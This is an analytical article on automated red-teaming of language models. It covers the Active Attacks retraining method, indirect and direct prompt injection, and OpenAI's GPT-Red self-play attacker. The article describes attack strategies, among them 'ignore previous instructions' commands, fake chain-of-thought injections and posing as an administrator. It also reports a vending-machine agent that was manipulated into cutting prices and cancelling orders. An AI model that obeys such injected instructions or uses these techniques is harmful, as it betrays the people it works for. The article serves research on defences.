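If stories succeed less often after retraining, they did not necessarily exploit a particular weakness. The target may have become more likely to refuse requests in general, in which case attacks using dialect would also fail more often. The original successes may also have been false. If the judge counted harmless stories as harmful, the target would learn to refuse harmless stories, and the recorded success rate would fall as it would after a real repair.

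### Repaired weaknesses and memorized prompts

Retraining can also teach a target to refuse only the prompts it has seen. Suppose the restaurant trains its assistant to refuse several hundred stories that ask for the sauce recipe. The assistant might memorize those stories, learn to guard the sauce recipe however anyone asks for it, or learn to recognize a request for any secret recipe inside a story. It would refuse all the training prompts in each case, so telling the cases apart requires held-out attacks, which the experimenter keeps out of the training data. This table gives invented success rates after retraining, for an assistant that previously failed on 60% of stories and 50% of dialect prompts:

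| Attacks in the test | Memorized the prompts | Guards only the sauce recipe | Recognizes requests inside stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories from the training data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New stories about the sauce | 55% | 5% | 5% |
| Stories about other recipes | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Dialect prompts about the sauce | 50% | 5% | 50% |

Only the last column shows that retraining repaired the target's weakness to stories, but the new stories should come from several attackers, because one attacker's stories may share phrasing that the target has learned to recognize. A fresh attacker should also adapt to the retrained target, since a fixed set of prompts can't show what that attacker would find. The test should also include harmless requests for stories, to check that the target hasn't stopped writing fiction.

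### Retraining during the search

Samvelyan and colleagues (2024) concluded that training a target on the prompts from their search made it more resistant to further attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) made retraining part of the search, so that attacks that worked earlier stop earning a reward.

The attacker, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, writes questions of at most 20 tokens on topics it chooses. Its reward is Llama Guard 2's estimate of the probability that the target's answer is harmful. The training method, a generative flow network, aims to produce every kind of successful prompt in proportion to its reward, rather than only the highest-scoring ones. Against a fixed target, the attacker still settled on a few easy topics.

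Training lasts 5,000 steps. After every 1,000, the program collects the successful prompts, has the target write refusals to them, and trains the target on those refusals. It then resets the attacker to its starting weights and clears its memory of past prompts. The target goes through four of these rounds, which add about 6% to the computing time. Finally, the researchers train a new attacker on the prompts from all the rounds.

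For comparison, they ran the same method against a fixed target, with the same number of reward queries. They then trained each target on 1,024 prompts from one version and tested it on attacks from both. Each pair of figures below gives the success rate of attacks found on a fixed target, followed by that of attacks found with Active Attacks.

| Target | Before safety training | Trained on fixed-target attacks | Trained on Active Attacks |
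|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.7% / 77.4% | 0.2% / 31.3% | 0.1% / 0.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.6% / 85.6% | 4.8% / 23.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.3% / 94.0% | 1.2% / 26.2% | 0.7% / 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.6% / 98.0% | 2.3% / 31.3% | 0.3% / 0.9% |

The middle column shows that targets trained on fixed-target attacks resisted those attacks almost completely but still failed on about a quarter to a third of those generated by Active Attacks. Training on Active Attacks protected the targets against both attackers.

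For Qwen, one version's attacks worked 0.07% of the time on a target trained against the other version, and attacks in the opposite direction worked 31.28% of the time. The abstract describes this as an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the figures are not rates before and after a change. The 31.28% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 25.5 points, so the size of the advantage varied greatly between runs.

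Active Attacks produced more varied attacks than the fixed-target version, but they worked less often on all four targets before safety training, averaging 89% compared with 97%. Against Qwen, its attacks covered six of Llama Guard's 11 hazard categories, while the sample prompts from the fixed-target version were all about privacy, mostly ways to find out where someone lives. Variety increased with each round until it leveled off after five.

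This shift was between request types rather than strategies. Most of the sample prompts are plain questions with no fiction, dialect or other disguise, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would change how an attacker asks. Restarting the attacker could also have led it to new topics by chance. A run that restarted the attacker but left the target unchanged would show how much the retraining contributed.

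Errors by the judge, Llama Guard 2, are another difficulty, because it supplied the reward, decided which attacks succeeded and assigned the categories. One sample attack counted as a success is a request for the standard treatment for tetanus, to which the target correctly names the antitoxin. Training a model to refuse that question lowers the measured success rate without fixing a vulnerability. Yun and colleagues also tried a different classifier, but the success rate they report for that run, 87.35%, and its margin of error are identical to those in a separate comparison of attacker models, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

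Retraining hardly changed Qwen's scores on six tests of general ability, in areas such as school science and common sense, but those tests don't measure how often a model refuses innocent questions that resemble harmful ones. A target that refused every question about medicine or home addresses could keep its scores and look almost perfectly safe.

The prompts found against Qwen were also useful for training other models. Nine models with up to 70 billion parameters resisted more than 97% of the combined attacks after training on the Active Attacks prompts. When trained on the fixed-target prompts instead, eight of the nine resisted between 56% and 91%. All these attacks came from attackers trained against the small Qwen model, so the results don't show how well the larger models would resist an attacker that adapted to them.

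### Prompt injection as a different kind of success

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker that trains alongside its targets on a far larger scale. Most of its published results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions the target should not obey into text that the target reads. The injection is direct if the instructions are in a user's message meant to override the developer's instructions, and indirect if they are in outside material such as an email, a web page or a file.

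For example, the restaurant's owner might ask the assistant to summarize this week's reviews, one of which contains an instruction to cancel tonight's bookings. The injection succeeds if the assistant cancels them. Canceling bookings is not harmful in itself, and the assistant should do it if the owner asks, so an injection's success depends on whose instructions the target followed. The success of a harmful request depends instead on what the target's answer contains.

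A program can often check whether an attack worked by looking at the target's actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, such as getting an email assistant to mark an urgent message as read. In 39 of them, a program checked whether the target had taken the forbidden action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the target's final reply concealed the attack from the user.

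Success rates for injections and harmful requests aren't comparable. A target can resist every indirect injection by ignoring instructions in the documents it reads, yet still give fraud advice to a user who disguises the request as a story. A model that never gives fraud advice might still follow an injected instruction to send money to a stranger. OpenAI reports the two kinds of test separately in its August update on GPT-5.6.

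### Self-play between GPT-Red and several defenders

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) use a training method they call self-play. The attacker and a group of targets, called defenders, learn at the same time by competing with one another. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

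Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or editing code. The program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The program checks that this version changes only what an outsider could, then inserts it and lets the defender continue. Both models then learn from their rewards.

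The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal within those limits, and nothing if the attack is invalid. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. A defender that ignored everything it read would be safe from injections but would fail many of its tasks. In the smaller share of training that uses harmful requests, the judge scores the answer by comparing it with a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it.

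In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training with several defenders, each resistant to different attacks, pushed it to look for each one's weakness. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual targets instead of relying on one attack for all of them.

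### From simple commands to more complex attacks

Early in training, the attacker mostly told the target to ignore its previous instructions. More complex attacks appeared later, including a family that OpenAI calls fake chain of thought. These attacks make the target mistake the attacker's text for its own chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers.

Wallace and colleagues describe a cycle in which the attacker finds a strategy, the defender learns to resist it, and the attacker moves on to another. They link these changes to dips in the attacker's success rate. A retraining test should produce this pattern if the strategies exploit real weaknesses. But as with AdvGRPO's co-training, the success rate could also fluctuate because the attacker finds new phrasings of an old strategy. The researchers identified the strategies by reading attacks and don't report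 what share of attacks used each one at different stages.

The attacker might also have needed time to learn the complex attacks, and could have developed them against a target that never changed. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, when the researchers trained only the attacker, it did better against the defender it had trained with but worse against others, and was more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. They mention this result but don't publish the figures.

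Another test paired attackers from different stages of self-play with defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against almost all defenders, including the early ones, so they had not lost their earlier skills. It would be useful to know which strategies they used against the early defenders. If they returned to simple commands, that would show they had abandoned them only because newer defenders resisted them.

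GPT-Red could still succeed with a simple idea after training. In one test, GPT-Red targeted an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50 by posing as a trusted administrator. It also got the agent to order a new item to sell at a loss and to cancel another customer's order.

The independent discovery of a similar attack is better evidence that the fake chain-of-thought attacks reveal a weakness in the targets and not just a habit of GPT-Red. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), researchers unconnected with OpenAI found a very similar attack at around the same time, while testing the company's open model gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs.

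### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by having it attack GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human participants in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, but GPT-5.1 may not have been new to it, because GPT-Red trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models.

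The people worked under different conditions from GPT-Red. The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 13 models and 41 scenarios, and could choose where to focus. A successful attack usually had to leave no trace in the target's final reply, so GPT-Red had an easier task if OpenAI's replica dropped this rule. The competition also ran most models, including the GPT-5 family, with reasoning turned off, so GPT-Red's task may have been harder if GPT-5.1 was reasoning in the replica.

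The unit of measurement is also uncertain. The announcement gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, but the paper gives an average attack success rate, which may instead be the share of attempts that succeeded.

Some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from testing its attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, but not as well as GPT-Red. The researchers point out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

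### What changed in GPT-5.6

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several earlier models. OpenAI reports that fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper gives these rates as 94.8% and 4.1%. GPT-5.6 also failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

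Such a large drop suggests that the training worked, although GPT-5.6 is newer and differs from GPT-5.1 in other ways. A controlled test would train two copies of the same model, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one without. Wallace and colleagues did a smaller experiment of this kind with direct injections. Defenders became resistant faster, and ended up more resistant, when their attacker was also learning than when it was fixed.

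The fake chain-of-thought attacks in the test came from an attacker that specialized in them. They can show whether GPT-5.6 recognizes that family, but not whether it would resist an unfamiliar one. OpenAI therefore held out attacks in other ways. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by their success rate against another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each kind of task and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software with many tools. Finally, it tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that people had written for the competition.

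| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Fake chain of thought | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Below 23% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition | 0% |

MIT Technology Review reports a success rate of over 90% for the strongest attacks against the original GPT-5. The 0% success rate for human attacks excludes one apparent success that turned out to be a grading error. The human attacks were a fixed set written for older models, so their writers had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

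GPT-5.6 resisted over half of the attacks in every held-out group, so it had clearly learned more than a list of prompts. But it still failed against some attacks, and the failure rate depended heavily on which ones OpenAI chose for the test. Some of these failures may come from labeling mistakes, which, according to the paper, can keep any model from a perfect score.

Some of the attackers trained for direct injection also exploited ambiguities in the rules or in the programs that checked them. Others asked for output so intricate that the target made formatting errors. Both count as successes for the attacker, but neither shows that it could take control of the target. A fall in such failures might mean that the target had become better at following fussy instructions, not more secure.

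Even the 0.05% failure rate on direct injections would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts.

OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not refuse more legitimate requests.

### One developer on both sides

OpenAI trained both GPT-Red and GPT-5.6, selected the held-out attacks and ran the tests. It keeps GPT-Red private to prevent others from using it. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests with the same attacker.

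GPT-Red finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, so the low success rates come from an attacker that had learned from earlier models. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but its weights did not change. To complete the retraining test, OpenAI would have to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and see which strategies it came to prefer. The company says that further self-play has uncovered new threats that can break existing models, which suggests that attackers do find other strategies. Dziemian and colleagues likewise note that adaptive attacks have broken defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%.

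GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and requests for harmful content. People still find attacks that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these to vary. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used expert and external testers with a range of methods, and says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, applies a fix and tests again.

A low success rate for one attacker doesn't limit how often another can succeed. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, two attackers started from the same model and learned from the same judge, yet Qwen failed on 0.2% of attacks from the one it had trained against and 31% of attacks from the other. An attacker built by another team, with a different starting model and reward, could differ from GPT-Red much more than these two differed from each other.
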